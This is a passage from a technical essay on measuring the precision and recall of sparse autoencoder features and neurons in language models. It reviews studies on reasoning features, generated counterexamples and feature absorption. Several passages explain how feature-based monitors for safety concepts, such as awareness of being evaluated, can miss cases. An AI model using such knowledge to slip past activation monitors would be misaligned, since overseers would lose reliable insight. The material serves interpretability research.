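The remedy is stratified sampling. The researcher divides the corpus into groups, labels a random sample from each, and multiplies each group's concept rate by the group's size to correct for the non-uniform sampling. Grouping by activation takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes every activation anyway. Grouping by concept requires a quick guess at where the concept appears, perhaps from a keyword search or a small classifier.

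Suppose a search flags 400 of the 998,000 inactive tokens as likely to contain the concept, and those 400 include 90 of the 100 misses. With 2,600 labels, the expected results would look like this.

| Group | Tokens | Labelled | Concept found | Each label stands for | Estimated concept tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, sampled from five bands | 2,000 | 400 | 272 | 1 to 11 tokens | 900 |
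| Inactive, flagged by the search | 400 | 200 | 45 | 2 tokens | 90 |
| Inactive, not flagged | 997,600 | 2,000 | 0 | 499 tokens | 0 |

Weighting the five activation bands by size, as before, gives a feature precision of 0.45, with a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.50. Estimated feature recall is 900/990, or 0.91, close to the true 0.90.

The interval for recall, however, is wide. The last group could still contain about 1,500 misses even though none appeared among the 2,000 tokens sampled from it, so the lower limit remains below 0.4. The search found many misses, but it can't establish how many it overlooked. If one of those 2,000 tokens had been a miss, it would have represented 499 tokens and cut the estimated recall from 0.91 to 0.60. Because a single miss in a heavily weighted group can change the estimate this much, a recall figure means little without an interval.

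The researcher can label many more unflagged tokens, improve the search until it misses a negligible number of cases, or make a narrower claim. For the narrower claim, the researcher checks flagged tokens for the concept, whether or not the unit is active on them. If 200 contain the concept and the unit is active on 180 of those, its recall for the kind of case the search finds is 0.90, with an interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.94. This figure is useful as long as the researcher reports it with a description of the search.

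These calculations assume perfect labels. A judge that mislabels one in a thousand concept-free tokens as containing the concept would report about 1,000 false misses among the inactive tokens, ten times the real number of misses. Apparent misses from the unflagged group therefore need to be rechecked before they are weighted by 499.

### Cheaper labels

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every input its own probability of selection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) used it to estimate correlation for labels of image-network neurons, because having three people check one label against the whole ImageNet validation set would cost about $600. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, first estimates how likely each image is to show the concept. The method then oversamples the images expected to contribute most to the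 correlation, based on their activations and SigLIP's estimates. It divides each sampled image's contribution by its probability of selection so that the oversampling doesn't bias the result.

In a trial on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", this needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error. Sampling by activation alone helped less. The paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a class found in one image per thousand would get far more false positives than true ones. Combining the raters' answers with SigLIP's prediction by Bayes' theorem reduced the number of labels needed by roughly another factor of five. The full study checked 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels for $720, with 90 images and two raters per pair, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two improvements. The expected error in each correlation was still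 12% to 16%.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the version published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, keeps the approach, but the costs have changed. The website Paper Notes summarises them as a roughly 40-fold reduction, from about $90,000 to $2,160.

In the 2025 study, the best labelling method had an average correlation of only 0.19, and the other four had between 0.12 and 0.16. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those two methods focus on top activations and produce overly specific labels, whereas the best method fits the whole activation range. The best method uses SigLIP to choose its labels, which might have given it an advantage, but it still came first when the raters' answers were combined without SigLIP's guesses.

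This way of sampling estimates correlation efficiently, and correlation depends mostly on hits. For the unit in the million-token table, if the guesses about the concept were perfect, more than 99% of the sampled tokens would be hits, and a sample of 90 would almost never include a miss. The estimated correlation would still be about right. Finding out what the unit misses requires sampling designed to estimate feature recall instead.

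Marchant and Rubinstein's method allows this because the user chooses the measure, which can be recall or a whole precision-recall curve. The method labels a small batch, updates its estimates of where the concept is, and uses them to choose the next batch, weighting each case as before. It matched or beat the alternatives on six of seven test problems. As the sample grows, the estimates of the measure converge on the true value and their errors approach a normal distribution, which gives an approximate interval. But if the sample contains no misses, the usual normal interval for recall has zero width around a perfect score, so the researcher has to return to the exact bound.

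## Activation without the concept

Two units can have the same number of false activations for different reasons. Depending on the reason, a researcher may need to reword the label, abandon it, or accept that no short label fits the unit.

### Where false activations come from

One reason a feature can activate without the concept is that it responds to a word or format that usually accompanies the concept. In transcripts of a model solving maths problems, "wait" often comes just before the model drops one approach and tries another, so a unit that fires on "wait" will look like a detector of backtracking. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the word without backtracking ("Please wait by the entrance") and one of backtracking without the word ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another").

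A label can also be narrower than what the unit detects, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" for a unit that responds to San Francisco landmarks in general. The false activations are then similar in meaning to the hits, and they count as hits under a broader label.

Some units have several unrelated triggers, like the neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text. If a label names only one trigger, activations caused by the others fall in cell B. Listing all the triggers improves feature precision, but someone who sees the unit fire still can't tell which trigger is present.

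Reading the false activations is often enough to show that a feature's label is too narrow or that the feature has unrelated triggers. A feature that responds to a word accompanying the concept is harder to spot, because the word and the concept may almost always occur together in the data, as French and parliamentary language did in the earlier example. Probe training sets often have the same problem.

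### Neurons that fire on most images

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured false activations in a network that classifies scenes. An automatic method had already labelled the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. The study collected Google images for each label and counted, at four thresholds, how many images without the labelled concept activated the neuron. It then repeated the count on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paid workers had filled in missing annotations.

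| Label and images | Any activation | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation, Google | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation, ADE20K | 44.9% | 34.3% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| Buffet, Google | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Buffet, ADE20K | 40.1% | 25.8% | 9.5% | 1.8% |

The central-reservation neuron fired on 95.5% of Google images of central reservations (the strips that divide some roads), but also on 85% of the other images. Combining neurons reduced these false activations. One skyscraper neuron fired on 54.9% of images without skyscrapers, while four neurons fired together on only 13.1% of them. However, the share of skyscraper images detected also fell, from 99.4% to 80.6%.

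The 12.4% for "buffet" is the false positive rate, B/(B+D), but the study treats it as a rough upper bound on the share of detections that are wrong. That share is B/(A+B), which depends on how common buffets are. If 100 images in 10,000 show a buffet, the neuron would fire above the 20% threshold on about 1,225 of the others and at most 84 of the buffet images, so about 94% of its detections would be wrong.

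### Choosing candidates for "reasoning"

Because some language models write out their reasoning before answering, researchers have searched for features that represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for such a feature. It should fire reliably on reasoning about many subjects and much less on other text. It should not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it should keep firing when someone paraphrases the reasoning.

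They found candidate features by the usual method of comparing two bodies of text. The reasoning text was either 1,000 passages from worked solutions to maths problems or 1,000 from more general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison text was 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Each passage was at most 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, ranked the features by Cohen's d (the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation), and took the top 100 as candidates.

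The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with both reasoning datasets, making 14 configurations. Eight more configurations used other models or other ways of ranking features, for a total of 22.

In the main configurations, the candidates' mean d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, a medium to large difference by convention, but they were weak detectors. When Ma and colleagues ranked the features of one layer by AUC instead, the best 100 had an average AUC of 0.667, so a typical candidate was more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary one only about two times in three. The two reasoning datasets also produced mostly different candidates. In six comparisons on Gemma 3 models, the datasets shared between 11 and 32 of their top 100 features, whereas a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both.

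These results are evidence against the candidates even without written counterexamples. They may slightly overstate the case, because the Pile includes academic writing and some of its passages probably contain reasoning.

### Inserting trigger words

Ma and colleagues next tested whether a few words could activate the candidates without any reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens, pairs and triples on which it fired most strongly in reasoning text, and put some of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as adding three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or replacing random words. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its strongest response. These are the results for the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations.

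| Response to inserted words | Cohen's d | Share of all candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| None or negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of candidates responded in each main configuration. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. Both ranges include small responses, and in the older Gemma 2 models only 1% to 8% of candidates had a large response.

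Chance explains very little of this. With 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 is just over three standard errors, so fewer than one feature in a hundred would reach it by luck, even in the best of eight attempts. A more plausible partial explanation is that the feature may respond to the disruption caused by inserting words into a passage. The study compared these passages with untouched text. Comparing them with passages that had random words inserted would have shown how much of the response came from these particular words.

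A response also doesn't show that the feature tracks only the words. A feature that tracked reasoning might react a little to "therefore", since the word is evidence of reasoning. A response as strong as the one to real reasoning would be hard to explain this way. In one Gemma 3 configuration, inserted words raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 of reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so a few very active features probably account for most of the rise in the average.

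### Searching for counterexamples

The candidates that didn't respond to inserted words might still have responded to longer phrases or to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, search for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and phrases, some reasoning passages that strongly activated it, and its activation on each token. Gemini guessed what triggered the feature, then wrote five ordinary passages that included the suspected trigger and five paraphrases of the activating passages that kept the reasoning but changed the wording to avoid the trigger.

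If M is the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples, the rules were:

- a valid false activation is a non-reasoning passage with an activation above 0.5M;
- a valid miss is a paraphrased reasoning passage with an activation below 0.05M.

Passages in between didn't count as counterexamples. The search ended when Gemini had at least three of each kind or had completed ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

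Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. Another 126 analyses from the other eight configurations also found none.

One phrase detector in Gemma 3 4B looked convincingly like a feature that represents a concept. It fired on the "I" of "First, I need to" in passages containing a plan for a calculation, but it fired just as strongly on "First, I need to wipe the table". When Gemini rewrote a sum about Olivia's marbles to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles", the feature stayed inactive, although the passage still included the addition of 7 and 2 to make 9. The feature had passed the insertion test, probably because that test used phrases of at most three tokens. The 26% of candidates that did not respond to inserted words may therefore include other phrase detectors.

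Other published counterexamples are more debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning passage contains a plan for answering a question about sourdough, starting with the wild yeast. The January 2026 preprint of the paper lists "deliberative planning" as a kind of reasoning, so this might be a hit. Conversely, some of the misses may contain no reasoning. One paraphrase only asserts that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants, and a reasoning feature could reasonably stay inactive on that.

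Gemini's descriptions are also new labels, such as "first-person procedural planning", and some may fit their features well. Ma and colleagues don't report feature precision or recall for them. If a new label is accurate, the feature's activations counted as false only because it was labeled "reasoning", and it may still be a good detector of something else.

### How common are the counterexamples?

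Three counterexamples of each kind refute the strict claim that a feature fires on all and only reasoning, but they don't show how often the feature is wrong. Gemini could write up to 50 passages of each kind. If each attempt independently had only a 10% chance of success, Gemini would still find at least three false activations with a probability of 89%, and at least three counterexamples of each kind with a probability of about 79%.

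The actual features were easier to fool than that. The 153 searches for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds took an average of 2.4 rounds, or about 12 passages of each kind. In 31% of them, one round was enough, meaning at least three of the five passages of each kind worked. Only three searches ran to the tenth round.

Even these success rates apply only to text that a model generated to activate the feature without the concept. Suppose a feature fires strongly on 1,000 passages in a corpus. Of these, 950 contain reasoning, and the other 50 are about chores but include "First, I need to". The feature's precision on that corpus is 0.95. A model could use the phrase to generate any number of new passages that falsely activate the feature, but the precision on the original corpus would stay the same. In a collection of household diaries, nearly all of the feature's activations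 might be false.

The search is therefore better evidence of what a feature responds to than of how reliably it indicates reasoning. If text about wiping a table activates a feature as strongly as text about planning a calculation, "reasoning" is the wrong label, even if the feature predicts reasoning well. To measure reliability, someone would have to sample the feature's activations in ordinary text and judge what share fall on reasoning. Ma and colleagues do not report that share.

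They also report no positive control, meaning a feature already known to fit its label that goes through the same search. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to these features and how much to the strictness of the test. The Arabic-script feature described earlier would be a good candidate. Nearly all its strong activations are on Arabic script, so it would be hard for a model to write other text that activated it above half its maximum. A miss would also be hard to produce, because the activation would have to stay below 5% of the maximum on every token of an Arabic passage. If that feature passed, it would show that a feature can pass the test, at least for a concrete concept.

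Wang and colleagues cite this work and measure rates instead. They trained several sparse autoencoders on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some took the activation at a single token as input, as usual, and others took the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. For each kind of reasoning, such as planning or backtracking, they chose a feature and fixed its threshold in advance. They then tested the feature on passages that kept the reasoning but lacked the usual cue words, and on passages that had the cue words but no reasoning.

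For backtracking, one chunk-level autoencoder's feature detected 66% of the passages with cue words removed, while the features from both token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. On the original passages, a token-level autoencoder had the highest recall across the different kinds of reasoning. Testing only on unaltered text would therefore have missed how poorly the token-level features detect backtracking without cue words.

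The chunk-level feature would probably still fail the search by Ma and colleagues. It misses about a third of the passages without cue words, so 50 attempts would almost certainly produce three misses, provided that some of them also fell below the stricter 5% limit. But it detects backtracking much better than a feature that misses 95% of the passages without cue words.

### Why an autoencoder might keep only the cue

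Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why features might track cue words. It treats the model's activations during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g is everything about reasoning that varies between passages, spread evenly and at random over many other directions, and b is its overall strength. The autoencoder's loss includes a penalty of λ for each unit of activation. When the directions are perpendicular, the autoencoder minimizes its loss by setting amounts smaller than λ/2 to zero and reducing the rest by λ/2.

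Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.2, and the varied part is spread over 400 directions. The cue drops from 1 to 0.9, so the autoencoder keeps 81% of the cue's squared strength. The varied part has the same total strength, but its amount in each direction is typically about 0.05, below the cutoff of 0.1. Nearly all of these amounts become zero, and the autoencoder keeps only about 1.2% of the varied part's squared strength. That share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A second theorem gives a similar result for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest amounts.

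The result depends on the assumption that the varied part is spread thinly. If all reasoning shared one stable direction, the same mathematics would imply that the autoencoder keeps that direction. The theorem explains how an autoencoder could lose reasoning, but it isn't evidence that reasoning has this structure. Ma and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't fully describe how autoencoders train.

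They limit their conclusions to single features chosen by comparing reasoning with ordinary text. A feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, and information about reasoning might be spread over many features or stored nonlinearly.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) gives some evidence that activations carry information about the reasoning operation. It used probes for different operations and compared occurrences of the same token across them. In the middle layers, the token's activations still differed by operation, so token identity can't explain the whole signal. The surrounding words could explain some of it, though, because they also differ between operations.

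### The features that others accepted

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment, in which they added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered questions. They used the top three candidate features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, each at twice its maximum activation. The tests were AIME, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions.

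| Feature added | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper summarises these results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates them. Steering with feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by 24 points, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably often failing to produce a usable answer. Steering too strongly along any direction can cause this, and the experiment used only one strength, so it provides little evidence about whether these features represent reasoning.

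Other researchers have reported gains. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched a version of DeepSeek-R1 for features active around ten words typical of a model's hesitation or reconsideration. They read activating examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and accepted 46 as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering with the best of these, using the same formula and strength, raised the AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7% (16 problems to 20). *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which selects features that make particular keywords more likely, reports a 7-point gain in accuracy from redirecting models that had taken a wrong path.

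The gains show that these features can be useful, but a feature that merely made a model write "wait" more often might also produce them. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting "wait" when a model was about to stop thinking improved its maths scores. Selection also inflates the results of Galichin and colleagues, who took most of the features in their final comparison from the nine that had already improved scores on another maths test. Eight of the 46 features had lowered scores on that test by up to four points.

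Galichin and colleagues also argue from when the features appear. They found none of the 46 in an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, and only 4% after further training on reasoning text. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. This is good evidence that the features are tied to what the model learned from reasoning training. But that training also teaches a model to use characteristic phrases when it hesitates, so features that only detect those phrases could appear under the same conditions.

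The 46 features have not been tested for false activations in ordinary text. The examples that Galichin and colleagues read all came from reasoning traces, which would rarely contain a sentence like "Please wait by the entrance" that might also activate a feature. Their paper doesn't discuss the January preprint by Ma and colleagues, which probably appeared after the paper's final version. Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder but selected their own candidate features, and they don't report testing the 46.

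## The concept without activation

Activating examples can't include a miss, because a miss is text that contains the concept but leaves the unit inactive. This matters most when people treat an inactive unit as evidence that the concept is absent. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) describes how researchers typically find features for safety work at Anthropic. They look for features that are active on transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, such as features for distress or for awareness of being evaluated, and can then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts. Every feature found this way has been active on the behaviour at least once, but its inactivity on a new transcript is reassuring only if it rarely misses the behaviour.

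By Bayes' theorem, an inactive unit multiplies the odds that the concept is present by

(1 − feature recall) / (1 − false positive rate).

For a unit that rarely fires, the denominator is close to 1, so the factor is roughly the miss rate. Suppose other evidence gives a 50% probability that a model suspects it is being tested. If the feature for that suspicion has a recall of 0.9 and stays inactive, the probability drops to about 9%. With a recall of 0.2, it drops only to about 44%. The feature's top-activating examples could look the same in both cases.

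### New text without a label

The generation scores described earlier start from a label, so a low score can mean either that the unit misses cases or that the label is too broad. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by not using a label. They run the model over two million tokens of text and collect the ten snippets that activate a feature most strongly, plus five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each snippet includes ten tokens on each side of the activating token. GPT-4.1 mini reads the snippets and writes ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. For a feature that activates on "watermelon", the new texts might describe a sorbet recipe or an eating competition.

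In early trials, adding an automatic label to GPT-4.1 mini's instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general, which fits the poor scores default labels received in He and colleagues' tests.

The main study used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061 after filtering. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some had low sensitivity, even among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability.

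| Sensitivity | Interpretable features | Share of 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

The paper's claim that "many interpretable features" have poor sensitivity overstates a figure of 6%, since the other 94% fired on more than half of their new texts. The result better supports the claim that a high interpretability score doesn't rule out a high miss rate. Across the 2,061 features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06) or how closely its direction resembles that of its nearest neighbour (0.06).

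Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one feature's sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82. It can't explain the 23, because the same feature would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 tries. A score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity of 0.74. These figures assume that the ten texts are independent, but GPT-4.1 mini wrote them in a single response and may have made the same mistake in several.

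### Were the new texts really misses?

A feature should stay inactive if the language model wrote a text that doesn't express the concept. To check for such texts, Tian and colleagues had people rate each of 102 texts against a feature's activating examples without knowing where the text came from. The features all had high interpretability scores.

| Text | Number | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
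| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 failed texts was "unrelated". With samples this small, the true gap between failed and real texts could be about 20 points instead of 4, but even then most of the misses would still count. If a feature had a sensitivity of 0.5, and 21% of its failures didn't count because the texts were not a close enough match, its corrected sensitivity would be about 0.56.

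The new texts don't just copy the activating examples either. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating example 3.1% of the time, while two activating examples shared one 3.7% of the time. Position is more of a problem, because about 30% of generated texts have five or fewer tokens before the token that should activate the feature, and these texts failed more often. Three of the eight features with zero sensitivity may have scored zero because their generated texts began with the expected trigger.

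The raters' judgement is also limited, because a feature may respond to a regularity that people don't notice. The texts that fail to activate it would then lack whatever it detects. This makes little practical difference to someone relying on the label, because the feature would still be inactive on text that any reader would say fits.

Sensitivity probably overestimates feature recall on ordinary text. Most of the 15 examples come from the top of the activation range, so the new texts imitate central cases of the concept. Occurrences that activate the feature weakly or are worded unusually have little influence on what GPT-4.1 mini writes.

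### Wider dictionaries and the features left out

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 sparse autoencoders of different sizes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. At a given size, sensitivity was higher when the autoencoder allowed more features to be active at once. Sensitivity also declined with size in a separate collection of smaller autoencoders. That collection covers seven designs, including the one used in Gemma Scope and the Matryoshka SAE, which its designers built to avoid problems of scale.

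All these averages exclude a large share of the features. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, which removed features that rarely fire. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers cut them to short snippets. The second rule is reasonable, because a feature that needs a long passage would fail on short generated texts for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. But in the Gemma Scope comparison, it removed 51% of the otherwise eligible features from the smallest dictionaries and 79% from the largest. For another 112 autoencoders, the paper lists an average sensitivity of 0.83 before this filter and 0.98 after it.

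The 6% figure therefore applies to fairly common features that respond to short stretches of text. Features for deception or for awareness of a test may well need more than ten tokens of context, and the study has no estimate for them. The decline with dictionary size is better supported. If the excluded features would mostly have scored low, filtering out more of them from large dictionaries makes the decline look smaller than it is. Tian and colleagues found the same trend with other cut-offs and after adjusting for how often features fire.

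### Why sparsity rewards exceptions

Some misses result from how researchers train sparse autoencoders. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that follow a general rule except on certain inputs, where a narrower feature fires instead. They call this feature absorption.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors s and t. On the word "sand", the relevant part of the activations includes s. On "short", it is s + t, because "short" also starts with S. An autoencoder can rebuild s + t in two ways.

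| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" feature | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| "Starts with S" feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total that the penalty counts | 2 | 1.41 |
| Result | s + t | s + t |

The autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the total feature activation, which training penalises. The "starts with S" feature must then stay inactive on "short", because the s component would otherwise be added twice. The autoencoder therefore learns an exception to the general rule for "short", while the "starts with S" feature still fires on "sand" as expected.

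The feature for "short" can absorb "starts with S" because "short" always starts with S. The reverse can't happen, because most words that start with S are not "short".

Chanin and colleagues showed this effect in a small simulation with four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first direction was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When all four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them exactly. They then made the second direction occur only together with the first, still in 5% of inputs. The first feature now fired only when the first direction was present without the second, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the two. The first feature had perfect precision for its concept but a recall of only 0.80, because the second direction was also present in a fifth of the concept's occurrences (5 of every 25).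 By the table's arithmetic, absorption lowers the average total for these two directions from 0.30 to about 0.27.

### Words that start with S, except "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a concept with an objective answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations on the word itself. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and, in each Gemma Scope autoencoder, picked the feature closest in direction to each probe.

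No autoencoder's features matched the probes' F1. Autoencoders that allow few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, while those that allow many tended to have the reverse. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the network and about 50 to 100 in the second half, although results varied by letter.

Feature 6510 in one of these autoencoders looks like a detector of words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so its recall is at least 0.68. In one test prompt, it fired on every listed S word except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

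The model still encoded the first letter of "short". Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other feature. Removing the S direction from feature 1085 before switching it off eliminated this effect. A monitor based on feature 6510 would have missed the first-letter information even though the model was using it.

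Absorption concentrates the misses in particular cases, so an average can hide them. Suppose "short" makes up 1% of the S words in a corpus and is the only one on which the feature fails to activate. The feature's recall would be 0.99 overall but zero for "short", and a random sample of 50 S words would have a 61% chance of not including "short".

### How common is absorption?

Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only if the probe correctly identifies the first letter while all the main features for that letter stay inactive. One other feature must also affect the answer much more than the rest when switched off, and its direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

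The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders that the researchers trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several features together carry the first-letter information or where the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved that information to a later token.

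Both patterns match those of Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity with more active features. They describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but neither study measured how many misses on generated text come from absorption.

First letters are an unusual concept because every word has exactly one. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in their simulated hierarchy, and there is no obvious reason why hierarchies of meaning would differ. A feature for dangerous requests could stay inactive on requests about one poison if that poison has its own feature. Their experiments don't show how often absorption affects concepts like this.

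### Splits that make sense and splits that do not

A concept can also be spread over several features without arbitrary exceptions. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Each misses the other's cases, but both have simple descriptions, and someone who knows about the pair can watch both. The researchers detected such splits by training a classifier on the best feature, then the best two, and so on, and checking whether F1 rose by more than 0.03. Adding a second feature made a clear difference for the letter L but hardly any for N.

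*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows experts the activating examples of two similar features side by side. One expert compared two features of Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fired only on "state". Feature 13143 therefore seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Judging each feature separately would not have exposed this gap, because the automatic label for feature 13256, which mentioned references to "state", was accurate.

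This is only a suspected exception. The tool shows eight activating examples for each feature, and if "state" accounted for a fifth of feature 13143's activations, eight random examples would still omit it about 17% of the time. Testing this would require running the model on sentences containing "state" and recording whether feature 13143 fires. Another of the three experts asked for this ability to type in text and see whether a feature activates.

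The experts' final counts suggest that such splits are rare, but the counts are probably too low. The experts put 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 features in this category (0.1% to 0.3%), with a classifier extending their judgements to features they hadn't read. Their sessions found only 23% to 44% of the features in this category when checked against a reference set that one of the researchers labelled with the help of a language model. The tool also skips pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity below a threshold, 0.40 by default. A screen like this would probably have missed feature 1085, which absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short", because the feature contained so little of the S direction.

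### Single units against trained classifiers

A probe trained directly on activations is not penalised for detecting two things at once, so its training does not favour making an exception for "short". If its weights point along s, then w·x is the same for s and for s + t, whichever SAE features fire. This may be part of why the probes did better on first letters.

Misses put a ceiling on how well a single feature can do. Take a feature that never fires without the concept and has a recall of R. When it is inactive on a concept case, that case ties with all the concept-free cases, so its AUC is

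R + (1 − R)/2 = (1 + R)/2.

A feature with a recall of 0.8 has an AUC of at most 0.9, even if its precision is perfect. A probe could reach 1 by scoring every concept case slightly higher than every non-concept case.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison of SAE features with ordinary classifiers, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the k features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. More features gave better results, so most of the comparisons used k = 16 or k = 128.

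Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with five standard methods trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and applies the one that does best on validation data to new data, and tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the results. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE classifier did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average AUC on the final test.

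SAE features did not help more when data were poor, though this might have been expected because each feature is supposed to correspond to a meaningful concept already. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The practitioner chose SAE classifiers on up to 40 datasets in these settings, but average performance did not improve. SAE classifiers also had no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison with up to half of the training labels randomly flipped. Logistic regression usually did better when the test text differed from the training text, for instance by being in another language.

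Other researchers have been more positive about groups of features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE features outperform raw-activation probes when little computing power is available at run time. When more is available, it recommends adding a task-specific prompt before probing. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers trained on feature activations could compete with raw-activation probes at separating harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. But they called raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most. These results concern classifiers trained on groups of features, so they don't support relying on a single feature because its examples look right.

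Part of the disagreement may come from the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features at first seemed better for several uses, including concepts spread over many tokens, but they matched those results with simple methods after improving the baselines.

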